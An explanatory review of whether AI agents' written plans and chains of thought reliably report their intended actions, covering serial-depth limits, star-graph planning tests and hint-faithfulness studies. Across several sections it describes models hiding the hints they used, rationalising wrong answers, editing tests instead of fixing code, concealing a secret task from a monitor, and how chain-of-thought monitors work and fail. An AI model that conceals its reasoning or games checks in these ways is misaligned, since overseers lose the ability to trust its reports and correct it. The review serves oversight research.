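# Written plans and amortized policies as sources of reports on what an AI system will do

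## Plans, policies and what a plan report is

A plan report is a statement to someone else of what a system intends to do and in what order. A courier gives one when she tells a customer that she will drop off two parcels in the old town and then come over the bridge. Companies now let AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the people responsible for these systems would like plan reports from them early enough to object. Whether such reports are easy to get, and whether they should be believed, depends partly on how the system chooses its actions. Some AI systems write out a plan in readable text before they act, while others apply a rule learned in training that goes directly from a situation to an action, with no written plan.

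"Plan" here means a representation of intended future steps that helps determine what the system does. An explicit plan is written in readable text before or during the action. A latent plan exists only in a neural network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

Most systems that write plans are built on a large language model, a network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT), before its answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this text as working memory, where the model writes down intermediate results and uses them later. In the training the paper considers, developers reward the final answer and do not grade the reasoning directly, so the chain of thought changes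 mainly through its effect on the answer.

A scaffolded agent is such a model placed in a loop of ordinary software. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), the scaffold mediates between the model and the outside environment and structures the model's reasoning and planning. Typically it passes the model a task, carries out the command the model writes, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. Many scaffolds also keep a task list and a memory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents with files that hold beliefs, desires, plans and observations as plain sentences. In these agents, the program determines what a "plan" or a "belief" does by specifying how the model processes it.

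One well-known example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe how its characters work in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. Everything a character observes goes into a "memory stream" as a sentence. The language model scores these memories for importance and draws general conclusions from them. Each day it also writes a detailed plan, which it adds to the same stream and can revise during the day. A character named Sam Moore woke up one day with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day canvassing. Anyone who opened Moore's memory stream that morning could have read the day's plan.

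### Direct and amortized optimization

Suppose a delivery robot has to get from a depot to a flat on the other side of town. It has a map and an estimate of the traffic, and it works out three routes: 14 minutes through the market, 11 minutes over the bridge, 17 minutes by the ring road. It stores the bridge route and follows it turn by turn. This is direct optimization. The system spends computation on the case in front of it, looking for the option that scores best on some objective. Here the robot computes

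r* = argmin time(r), over r in {market, bridge, ring road}

and with times of 14, 11 and 17 minutes, r* is the bridge. A chess program that unrolls a tree of possible moves before each turn does the same thing over a vastly larger set of options.

A second robot does the same job with a trained network that maps each junction to a turn. Its developers collected a large set D of examples, each pairing a situation s (the junction, the address, perhaps the traffic) with a good turn a*. They then adjusted the network's parameters φ until its outputs f(s; φ) came as close as possible to the good turns:

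φ* = argmin E[L(a*, f(s; φ))], over φ, with (s, a*) from D

L is the penalty for a wrong turn, and E is the average over the examples. On the street, the robot evaluates f(s; φ*) once at each junction and turns accordingly. That calculation contains no list of routes and no travel times. This is amortized optimization, and the trained network is an amortized policy, a learned mapping from situation to action that reuses past training instead of searching afresh for each choice. The developers do a large amount of computation once and spread it over every later delivery, as an accountant spreads the price of a van over the years of its use.

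Amortization can make decisions much faster. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) compares a policy trained to control a humanoid body with a numerical optimizer that solves the same three-step control problem from scratch. The policy was about 700 times faster, at 5.8 milliseconds a decision. The optimizer was a general-purpose one, and the tutorial notes that standard control methods are often better suited to the job, so a different baseline would give a different ratio. The drawback of the network is that it depends on its training examples. A search with unlimited computing time finds the best option, whereas a network can do no better than its training supports, and it may do much worse at a junction unlike any in D.

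Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a closely matching distinction between methods that use a model of the environment (model-based) and methods that don't (model-free). *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* sets out the common framework, which consists of states S, actions A, a function T that gives the state an action leads to, and a function R that gives the reward that follows. The learner estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after action a in state s, and picks actions with high values. A model-based learner estimates Q by learning T and R. It represents, for example, that a left turn at this intersection leads to Cedar Street, and how desirable Cedar Street is. A model-free learner estimates Q from what followed each action in the past. It keeps its estimates in a look-up table or a fitted function, which returns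 values quickly, but as *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* points out, it has no representation of the environment's causal structure. The match with amortized optimization is not perfect, since picking the highest stored value is itself a tiny optimization, but it covers only the next action, and later steps are never represented.

If the bridge closes, the planner removes it from its map, searches again and takes the 14-minute route through the market. The network keeps turning toward the river if nothing in its input reflects the closure. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* gives the general rule that a model-free system cannot change its policy after the environment changes until it directly experiences the long-term consequences of the old policy. Psychologists use much the same test on animals and people. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, review experiments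 in which the experimenter trains subjects to act for a reward, makes the reward worthless (for instance, by feeding them that food until they will eat no more), and watches whether they stop. In one human study, the lightly trained group responded to the change but the heavily trained group did not, because long practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

While nothing changes, though, behavior alone may not show which sort of system produced it. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, describe Pengi, a program they wrote to play a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one position the penguin has to walk to a cube, kick it so that it stops in line with a bee, walk round it, and kick it again. A planning program would write down these four steps and make the last kick because its counter had reached four. Pengi, which stores no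 plan, could make the same kick because its visual system registered a cube in line with a bee at that moment. Agre and Chapman wired Pengi by hand, so it is not strictly an amortized policy, but the example is still a good reason not to infer a stored plan from orderly, purposeful behavior.

Real systems mix planning with amortized computation. Dolan and Dayan treat model-based and model-free control as ends of what is probably a spectrum. The Go program AlphaGo searched ahead before each move, but used trained networks to suggest moves and judge positions. Developers of language models can add computation when the model answers, by having it write many answers and keeping the one that a scoring program rates highest, or during training, by training the model on those scores until a single answer is good enough. A reasoning model mixes the two within one chain of thought. Each token comes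 from a pass through a trained network, which is amortized computation, but with enough tokens the model can list three routes, write 14, 11 and 17 beside them, and choose the route with the smallest number.

Agents also mix plans and policies. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and found that agents without an explicit plan fell back on workflows learned in training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. An agent with a plan may do the same wherever the plan doesn't specify what to do. A policy that produces no written plan may still contain a latent one, though researchers disagree about how much search a network can carry out within a single pass.

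### The cost of a report

If someone asks the planning robot, still at the depot, whether it will cross the bridge, it looks up its stored route, finds the bridge on it, and answers yes. It can add that the trip will take 11 minutes and that the next best route would take 14. The same question has a true answer for the robot with the trained network, because the network and the street layout together determine where it will go. But that answer isn't stored in the robot, so someone has to work it out, for example by running the policy forward on a map. Explaining why this robot will take the bridge and not the market is harder still, because it never compared the two.

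The claim under test is therefore that an agent with a written plan can report it just by copying the text, while an amortized policy has no such text to copy. If this is right, agents that write their plans should be able to report them honestly with almost no extra work.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend about the strongest version of the underlying idea, that we can determine a language agent's plans "by looking at what sentences are written down in its memory". They contrast such agents with Gato, a single network trained to handle text, images and games, whose particular actions they think can be hard to explain. They concede that the language model inside the agent is as opaque as any other network, and compare it to the neurons beneath a person's stated reasons. They also consider the worry that the model might add its own goals to the plan. They reply that nobody tells the model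 that its outputs drive an agent, and that anything it stored in memory for later would be visible. The first half of this reply is weaker than it was, because developers now train models specifically to act as agents, with instructions that list the available tools. The second half assumes that a reader would understand what the stored text was for.

It is easier to judge whether a report is "nearly free" by considering separately the effort needed to have a plan, find it, put it in words, and state it truthfully.

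The planning robot had to search for a route to make the delivery, so producing the plan for a report takes no extra computation. The other robot has no route, so somebody must construct one if its report is to mention it, which brings back some of the computation that training was supposed to save. Similarly, when an operator makes an agent write plans only in order to read them, all the time and tokens used for planning are extra.

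Finding the plan is trivial when it is stored in a known place, as the robot's route is. It is harder in an agent's memory file that holds several hundred notes, with last week's abandoned plan next to today's. Finding a latent plan is a research problem. Plans also differ in how hard they are to put into words. A plan in English needs no translation, a list of coordinates needs a little, and a pattern of activations can't be translated until someone establishes what it represents.

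Copying the stored route takes the least effort, while a false answer requires inventing a route that fits whatever the customer sees later. For a language model this extra effort is slight, because it can write a false itinerary about as fluently as a true one. An explicit plan leaves the system almost no work in forming, finding or wording an answer, so a true report is easy to give. Whether the system gives one depends on what its training and its situation reward. A truthful report can still turn out wrong, for example if the bridge closes five minutes after the robot has promised to cross it.

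### Four conditions

The claim holds for a given system only if the plan is written, it drives the action, it contains what the reader wants to know, and training keeps all of this true.

The first condition is often met only in part. For example, a coding agent may write a list of five steps, then choose the forty commands that carry them out by trained habit. The explicit plan covers only the steps, so the agent's answer to a question about the commands comes from an amortized policy.

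Agre and Chapman distinguish two views of what it means to use a plan. On the plan-as-program view, a simple mechanism executes the plan exactly, so the text directly determines what happens. The planning robot works this way, since its controller reads the next turn from the stored route. On the plan-as-communication view, which Agre and Chapman prefer, the user continually decides what to do and treats the plan as one resource among others. A reader can learn the coming actions from a plan-as-program, barring accidents, but a plan-as-communication is only evidence about them, and the strength of that evidence still has to be measured.

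Language agents come in both forms. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that declare no plan, agents that declare a plan and then act step by step with the plan in view but not enforced, and agents whose software enforces the declared structure. When the plan was not enforced, the agents often failed to carry out its steps in order. In those runs, a report copied from the plan would have misled readers about what the agent would do.

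People can successfully follow a written plan that does not contain what a reader wants to know. Agre and Chapman gave three people who did not know the area directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away, beginning "left out the door, down to the end of the street". All three arrived, although the directions omit a detour around a fence, the lack of a sign for Essex Street near the relevant corner, and the need to cross the Avenue de Lafayette. A reader cannot tell from the directions alone whether the walker will cross the Avenue, though anyone who follows them will. The writer left out the crossing because a walker can see what to do on getting there.

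Even what a plan does state needs interpretation. In Agre and Chapman's videotapes of people playing cooperative arcade games, one player would call out "Turn left!" and the other usually would not turn at once, because she might first have to reach the doorway or shoot a monster on the right. Observers generally agreed that she had followed the instruction. A software agent's plans leave similar gaps, which can be harmful. "Make the failing tests pass" is a reasonable plan entry, but it does not specify whether the agent will repair the program or edit the tests.

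The fourth condition concerns training, because the other three can hold today and fail in the next version of the same system. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a chain of thought for its style or content might make it a less faithful guide to how the model makes decisions.

### Reading a trace and receiving a report

A technician can learn the planning robot's route by opening the file where the robot stored it, and a customer can learn it by asking the robot. The file is a trace, which is text or data that the system produced in the course of its own work, and the robot's answer is a report. Only the customer has to rely on the robot's honesty. The technician can also check the report against the file. If the file gives the bridge route but the robot told the customer it would take the market route, the technician can catch the false report before the robot leaves the depot. Without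 the file, there would be no evidence that the report was false until the robot reached the bridge.

Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect a reasoning model's chain of thought to differ from its outputs. Developers reward the outputs for looking helpful and harmless. As long as they do not reward the chain of thought for the same thing, it may contain what the model has learned to keep out of its outputs, including an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues do not extend this argument to all text that looks like reasoning. When a user prompts an ordinary language model to think step by step, the resulting text is closer to a report, because training has pushed it to look good along with the rest of the model's output. A scratchpad counts as a trace to the extent that the system writes it to get the work done. If the system writes it for a reader, the reader has to trust the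 system, as with any other report.

An overseer who has access to a trace may still be unable to use it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that separate evidence is needed for whether anyone can see a chain of thought, whether it reflects the computation behind the answer, and whether a monitor can detect the behavior of interest. In one of their studies, three language models acted as a jury on another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 test cases it matched the human verdict 42 percent of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have scored 53 percent. It unanimously accepted one claim of a memory overflow that human reviewers rejected as technically wrong. In their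 other study, a monitor correctly distinguished answers that a misleading hint had changed from those it had not, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer, so the result does not show that the chain of thought helped. Both studies are small and neither concerns plans as such, but they count against assuming that an overseer who has the text has understood it.

Many readers never see the raw trace. Li and colleagues rank the available material by its distance from the computation: internal activations, the raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away can lose or distort information. A summary may drop hedges and changes of mind, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, as a deliberate safety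 design. Anthropic provides raw text, a model-written summary or only a signature, depending on the setting, and Google displays the full text in its console but passes only a signed token to programs that call the model. A customer who compares an agent's stated plan with a summary of its reasoning is therefore comparing two accounts, and has to trust whatever wrote the summary as well as the agent.

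## When a plan has to be written down to be carried out

If a system writes down its plans without needing to, it could stop, and nobody would have a text to copy into a report. But most language models can't do certain tasks without writing, because of the way a network passes results from one step of a calculation to the next.

### Serial depth

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. To produce a token, a transformer runs the text so far through the stack. At each layer, every position in the text can use what the layers below computed at that position and at earlier ones, so results move up the stack and forward through the text, but never back down. A model with 60 layers does 60 rounds of computation and then has to emit a token. A longer prompt adds no rounds, because the model processes all positions in parallel.

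Only the token the model writes returns to the first layer, as input to the next pass. The model can then continue from that result with another 60 rounds. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point.

Suppose five parcels sit in five lockers, and each line of a long list tells a clerk to rearrange them in some way. The clerk wants to know which locker holds the red parcel at the end. The clerk can save time by combining neighboring lines into pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that 1,000 lines take about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

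Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision cannot solve the locker problem for lists of every length if it must answer at once. They also proved that writing removes this limit, because a fixed-depth transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything a circuit of T simple logic gates can. Roughly, the model writes the value of one gate per token and looks up the earlier values that gate needs. In their experiments on the locker problem and two other serial tasks, transformers that answered directly needed many layers or failed altogether, while those that wrote intermediate steps needed only a few layers.

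Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a chain of thought adds little computational power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input's length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between writing ten tokens and writing a thousand. All these theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters as inputs grow without limit. They don't establish what a particular model can compute, or whether training finds those parameters.

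Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated limits for particular models. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations that a model can carry out without a readable step in between. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding four numbers has a depth of two (two sums side by side, then the sum of those). For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the depth is at most

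11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens this comes to 11,662, and halving the text would lower it by only 20. Writing 100 tokens, by contrast, allows a chain up to 100 times as long.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count operations slightly differently. They found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and only slow growth in recent years. Summaries, memory files and messages between agents do not raise the figure if they are ordinary text. An agent that works for a week from text notes can therefore take no more hidden steps in a row than a single pass allows. Memories stored as activations would raise that limit. The measure has a deliberate gap, though, because it treats text as readable even if training has garbled it.

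The number of steps per token can also vary in some designs. Some newer models can run the same layers several times before they emit a token, a method called recurrent depth. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra uses this method, but Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Necessity and propensity

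Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity, meaning that a model cannot do some tasks without writing out its reasoning. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out reasoning even when they could manage without it. This tendency can persist despite instructions. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, had to leave the open model Qwen 2.5-7B out of one test because it kept writing reasoning after they told it to give only the answer.

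If a system needs a written plan to do its task, overseers could learn the plan with little extra effort by reading it, and that access would be hard to take away. Removing or changing the text changes the result, and if the system stopped writing, it would fail at the task. To hide the plan from its overseers, it would have to write in a way that they misread.

When a model writes its plan down out of propensity rather than need, a report takes just as little effort to get for now. But the model could do the task equally well without the text, so the reader depends on its habit of writing plans down. Korbak and colleagues mention two ways this habit might end. A model might become aware that someone monitors its reasoning, or developers might penalize long chains of thought and so teach the model to skip steps.

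The difference matters most when an overseer finds no plan. Suppose she searches an agent's written reasoning for a plan to copy itself to an outside server and finds none. If she can understand the text, and working out such a plan would take far more steps than the model can do without writing them down, she has good evidence that no such plan exists. If the model could have worked it out without writing, she has learned very little.

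A model that has to write down a plan may not have to write down all of it. One that can look five junctions ahead without writing could in principle find a twenty-junction route by writing down every fifth junction. Korbak and colleagues add that a model might write down only innocent reasoning and leave the incriminating reasoning in its activations. A model might also give words private meanings, but they think this unlikely by default, because models first learn to write by imitating human text and tend to go on using words as people do. They also say it is unclear how much of the past success in catching misbehavior from chains of thought came from models needing to write out their reasoning, and how much from their tendency to do so even when they didn't need to.

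### The star-graph experiments

A depth of 11,662 basic operations could allow many planning steps or only a few, depending on how well the network uses those operations. Xu and colleagues measured the number of planning steps directly with a route-finding puzzle on a star graph, which has a central point, the source, and several branches of equal length running out from it. The model receives a list of connections in random order, the source, and a target at the end of one branch. It must name the first point on the way from the source to the target without writing anything else.

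Here is a small example with three branches:

5–1, 9–4, 7–3, 2–9, 6–10, 1–8, 7–2, 3–6, 7–5

The source is 7 and the target is 8. The first step from 7 could be to 3, 2 or 5, each of which begins a branch of three points. The numbers and the order of the list are random, so nothing near 7 favors one branch, and a guess is right one time in three. The solver can instead work backward from 8 to 1, then to 5, then to 7, which shows that the first step is to 5. A solver who stops at 1 knows that the route ends 1–8 but still cannot choose between 3, 2 and 5.

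The depth of a puzzle is the number of points on each branch, which is three here. Xu and colleagues left out depth two, where the answer is the target's neighbor. They trained each model on puzzles of a single depth and corrected only its final answer, so a model that could trace two links out of four would score no better than one that guessed. They wanted to see whether a model would discover the entire method by itself.

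To compare puzzles with different numbers of branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of branches. Guessing gives 0 and perfect play gives 1. An accuracy of 70 percent is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model counted as able to plan at a given depth if, for at least one number of branches, guessing would have produced its score less than once in 100,000 tries. The ceilings below are therefore the greatest depths with any sign of planning, and a model may be unreliable there.

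| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on the puzzle | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on the puzzle | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-4o is vastly larger than the small transformer, which has 1.6 million parameters, but its depth ceiling was only two steps higher. Versions of the small transformer with 16 and 32 layers still stopped at depth three. Size helped more with breadth. The small transformer failed on puzzles with ten branches even at depth three, while the fine-tuned language models solved them easily.

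The failures were abrupt. In training, a model typically first learned to name any neighbor of the source, which is no more accurate than guessing. Its accuracy then either jumped to near-perfect or stayed at chance. GPT-4o solved almost every puzzle of depth five, except those with four branches, where it learned nothing. At depth six it was guessing. GPT-5.4 declined more gradually. OpenAI offers no public fine-tuning for this model, so Xu and colleagues could only prompt it, with its reasoning switched off. With solved examples, its average skill was 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six, and by depth eight it showed no sign of planning. They tested both OpenAI models on only 100 puzzles per setting, so small differences between them mean little.

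### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Models could carry out longer silent plans than they could learn to make through direct training. Xu and colleagues took models trained on puzzles of depth five and tested them on deeper ones with no further training. The best still did better than chance at depth eight, which is the paper's headline figure, though its detailed results for GPT-4o imply nine. Models trained directly on depths six, seven or eight never did better than guessing.

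The mistakes on deeper puzzles fit this account. Models often named a point that was on the correct branch but too far out. Someone would make the same mistake in the example above by stopping the trace one link too early and answering 1. Such errors made up 95 percent of Qwen 2.5-7B's total.

In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out the route backward from the target, which for the small puzzle gives "8 1 5". The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and solved puzzles of depth twenty, the deepest in the study, almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that the puzzle is easy for a model that can write, but the control changed two things at once, by giving the models room to write and by showing them every step during training.

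A further experiment partly separates the two. Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write the whole route, then removed the written points one at a time until only the answer was left. Afterward it could silently solve two-branch puzzles of depth six, twice its earlier limit, but with three or more branches it got no deeper than before. The teaching had helped the network plan silently, but only as far as its size allowed.

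Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much further by changing the training examples. They trained a six-layer transformer on a similar task, with equal proportions of short and long routes and nothing that would reward a shortcut. The model almost always found the correct next point, which Xu and colleagues describe as silent planning over at least 15 steps. Short routes gave the model something to learn from early on, and longer ones only required repeating the same operation more times.

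Saparov and colleagues also traced how the network did this. For each point, it keeps a set of other points within reach, and each layer merges these sets. If 5 can reach 1 and 1 can reach 8, the next layer records that 5 can reach 8. When the reach doubles at every layer, four layers are enough for 16 steps, so Xu and colleagues' models probably didn't stop at three or five steps for lack of layers. But learning this method took 883 million examples on graphs of at most 41 points, and larger graphs remained hard to learn even for larger models.

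### From star graphs to real tasks

Xu and colleagues argue that if similar limits hold elsewhere, models will have to write out complex plans unless they are trained to plan without writing. That would help people who rely on reading chains of thought. However, a limit on what models discover in training is a weaker safeguard than a limit on what they can execute, because a change in the training data can remove it. Ordinary training probably resembles the mixture of short and long routes more than training at a single depth, since textbooks and practice tasks contain both easy and hard problems. But GPT-5.4 had been through such training and still showed no silent planning beyond seven steps, and few real skills have hundreds of millions of training examples without shortcuts.

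The ceilings therefore tell us more about what those models had learned than about what transformers can learn. They also date from April 2026, and no-CoT capability (how hard a task a model can solve without writing any reasoning first) rises with better pretraining and some changes of architecture, as Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

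Path-finding is an unusually easy kind of planning to do in parallel, as the merging method shows. Planning under uncertainty looks harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result on Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning in which the same action can lead to different outcomes by chance. That result implies that no low-depth circuit can solve the general problem if some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true. A transformer would then have to write out part of its planning for large enough tasks of this kind, however well it was trained.

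Many everyday tasks have less need for a written plan because they contain clues that a star graph lacks. A driver can follow signs to the airport without planning each turn, and an error message may show a coding agent which file to open next. A model that has met a type of task many times may also recall a plan instead of searching for one. For example, a model that has memorized a twelve-step recipe can begin without working anything out. Whether a model has to write depends on how many dependent steps it needs to find the plan, and even a long plan may take few steps to find.

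*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarizes a finding by Emmons and colleagues that written reasoning tends to be more revealing when a task requires it. But a harmful plan may be too short to require any. A coding agent that edits the tests instead of fixing the program, for example, has made only one choice. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the gravest risks, such as a model secretly copying itself elsewhere, to involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. They acknowledge that other dangerous actions will need little reasoning, especially as people give AI systems more high-stakes work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise warned in a January 2026 brief that monitoring the chain of thought will miss harms that do not depend on complex reasoning.

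The harmful part of a long plan can be short enough that an agent doesn't need to write it down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that models in the Qwen-3 family form some plans without writing them. An agent might need to write out eighteen steps of a legitimate job and still be able to plan two harmful ones without writing them down. A report copied from its text would then describe the eighteen steps accurately but omit the two that its overseers most needed to know about.

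## How much of the acted-on plan appears in a reasoning model's chain of thought

Suppose a courier writes in her notebook, "Over the bridge, because the market is crowded on Fridays." A colleague who finds the note might wonder whether she will take the bridge, whether the note affects her route, and whether the crowd is her real reason. He could test the second by replacing the note with one that gives the market route. He might doubt the reason because he knows her sister runs a café at the far end of the bridge. If the café is the real reason, the note still correctly predicts her usual Friday route. It will mislead him only when something changes. For example, if the market is empty one Friday, he might go there to meet her, but she will still take the bridge.

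A chain of thought may predict what the model does, cause it, or give the model's reasons for it, and it can do one of these without doing the others. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Much of the evidence on faithfulness concerns reasons, but someone who wants a report of the model's plan mostly needs to predict what the model will do.

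### Hints slipped into questions

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known experiments on whether reasoning models disclose the reasons for their answers. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A, and another was invented metadata containing the answer. In a more worrying version, they told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave it the answer, and let it decide whether to use it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, for example from D to C, the researchers inferred that the hint had caused the change and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

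The models' chains of thought usually did not mention the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 percent of the time, and R1 39 percent. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. The chains of thought that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average, so the omissions weren't made to save space.

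The researchers also tested whether a model that relied more on its reasoning would mention hints more often. They trained Claude on hard math and coding problems, rewarding it only for correct results. Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the question is about what raises the risk of cancer, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long case for fish and never mentions the hint, so a reader would correctly predict its answer but misunderstand why it chose that answer.

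Disclosure varies a great deal between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Among the 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, disclosure ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Disclosure also varies with the hint's content. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three different ways, the overall disclosure rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

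Young also compared the chain of thought with the answer that the user sees. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers. The search can't distinguish an admission from a passing mention, so the first figure may be too high. The large gap still suggests that someone who reads the chain of thought will learn much more about these hints than someone who reads only the answer.

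### Hints that take work to use

Some researchers think these experiments use the wrong test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that treating every unmentioned hint as unfaithful assumes that a network's computation can be cleanly written out as a step-by-step narrative. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025 by Deng, Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had already raised a related objection. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses when it needs one. A model can process the remark about the Stanford professor in a single pass through the network, so it doesn't need to write about it.

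METR therefore made the hints, which it called clues, harder to use. One of its 131 clues was an email exchange about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The exchange includes an instruction to add 4 to the original length, 11 inches, which gives the target answer, 15. To test whether a model needed to write out its reasoning to use a clue, the researchers asked it for the clued answer with no reasoning and repeated this with 100 variations. If it was right at most 1 percent of the time, they counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought. Without reasoning, every model got the three clues copied from Anthropic's earlier tests right at least 99 percent of the time.

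METR also corrected a weakness in how the original test established that a model had used a hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given 198 science questions twice without hints, it got 52 wrong the first time, then answered 16 of those correctly the second time. A model can therefore reach the hinted answer by luck, in which case it has no use of the hint to disclose. Anthropic's later work corrected for guessing among all the options, but not for guessing among the two or three left after a model rules some out. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult math problems that have whole-number answers, and kept only those that a model had failed all ten times it tried. If the model then solved one with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

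Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed to reason in writing to use the clue, the researchers found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the steps from clue to answer nor mentioned using the clue. They suspect they may have misjudged even those three.

This near-perfect result depends on accepting the steps alone as sufficient. When the researchers also required the chain of thought to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even on hard clues. The researchers illustrate the difference with an invented chain of thought for a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In it, the model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. A reader can follow the arithmetic to the answer, but the model gives a false account of where the numbers came from.

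METR then tested whether a monitor could catch clue use without being told about the clue. It gave the monitor, OpenAI's o3, the math problem, the chain of thought and the answer. The monitor flagged 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2 percent of those that did not. Even when the clue took no work to use, it caught about 99 percent of the runs that used one, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious when no derivation comes before it.

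These figures probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice. Without special prompting, the models often ignored the clues and tried to solve the original problems, so the researchers used a forceful and rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues. They acknowledge that prompts like this produced odd text, which was probably easier to detect. The runs with clues also used problems the model could not solve, while the runs without clues used problems it could. An overseer of a working system would not have this difference to help her. If only one run in 1,000 involved misconduct, a monitor with these error rates would raise about 99 correct alarms and 3,800 false ones in 100,000 runs.

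The finding about steps has held up better against attempts to break it. Professional prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of clues. In one attempt, they told the model to think like a caveman who feels answers from the trees and the stars. The model attributed its answers to the stars, but on hard clues it still wrote out the arithmetic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a similar test. The researchers asked the model to secretly solve a math problem during a programming job and hide the answer in its code. They chose problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. GPT-6 Astra solved some of them, but a monitor set up to look for irrelevant math in its reasoning and actions caught it every time.

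### Whether the text repeats a decision already made

A model could settle on its answer first and then write out every step. The text would then predict the action without causing it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such early decisions in the activations of two models. They trained a probe, a small add-on network, to predict the model's final answer from its activations at each point in the chain of thought. If the model had settled on an answer before it began to write, the probe should have been able to predict that answer from the activations at the start.

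One of the twelve tasks asks whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. In 5 3 8 3 3 1, for example, 3 appears an odd number of times. All the digits are in the prompt, so a network could in principle count them before writing anything. But the probe did no better than chance until the model's text reached the last digit, when its accuracy rose above 90 percent. Another task asks whether two points lie on the same loop, and the probe could read the answer only after the text had traced a complete path or loop. Without a chain of thought, the models' own answers on both tasks were close to random.

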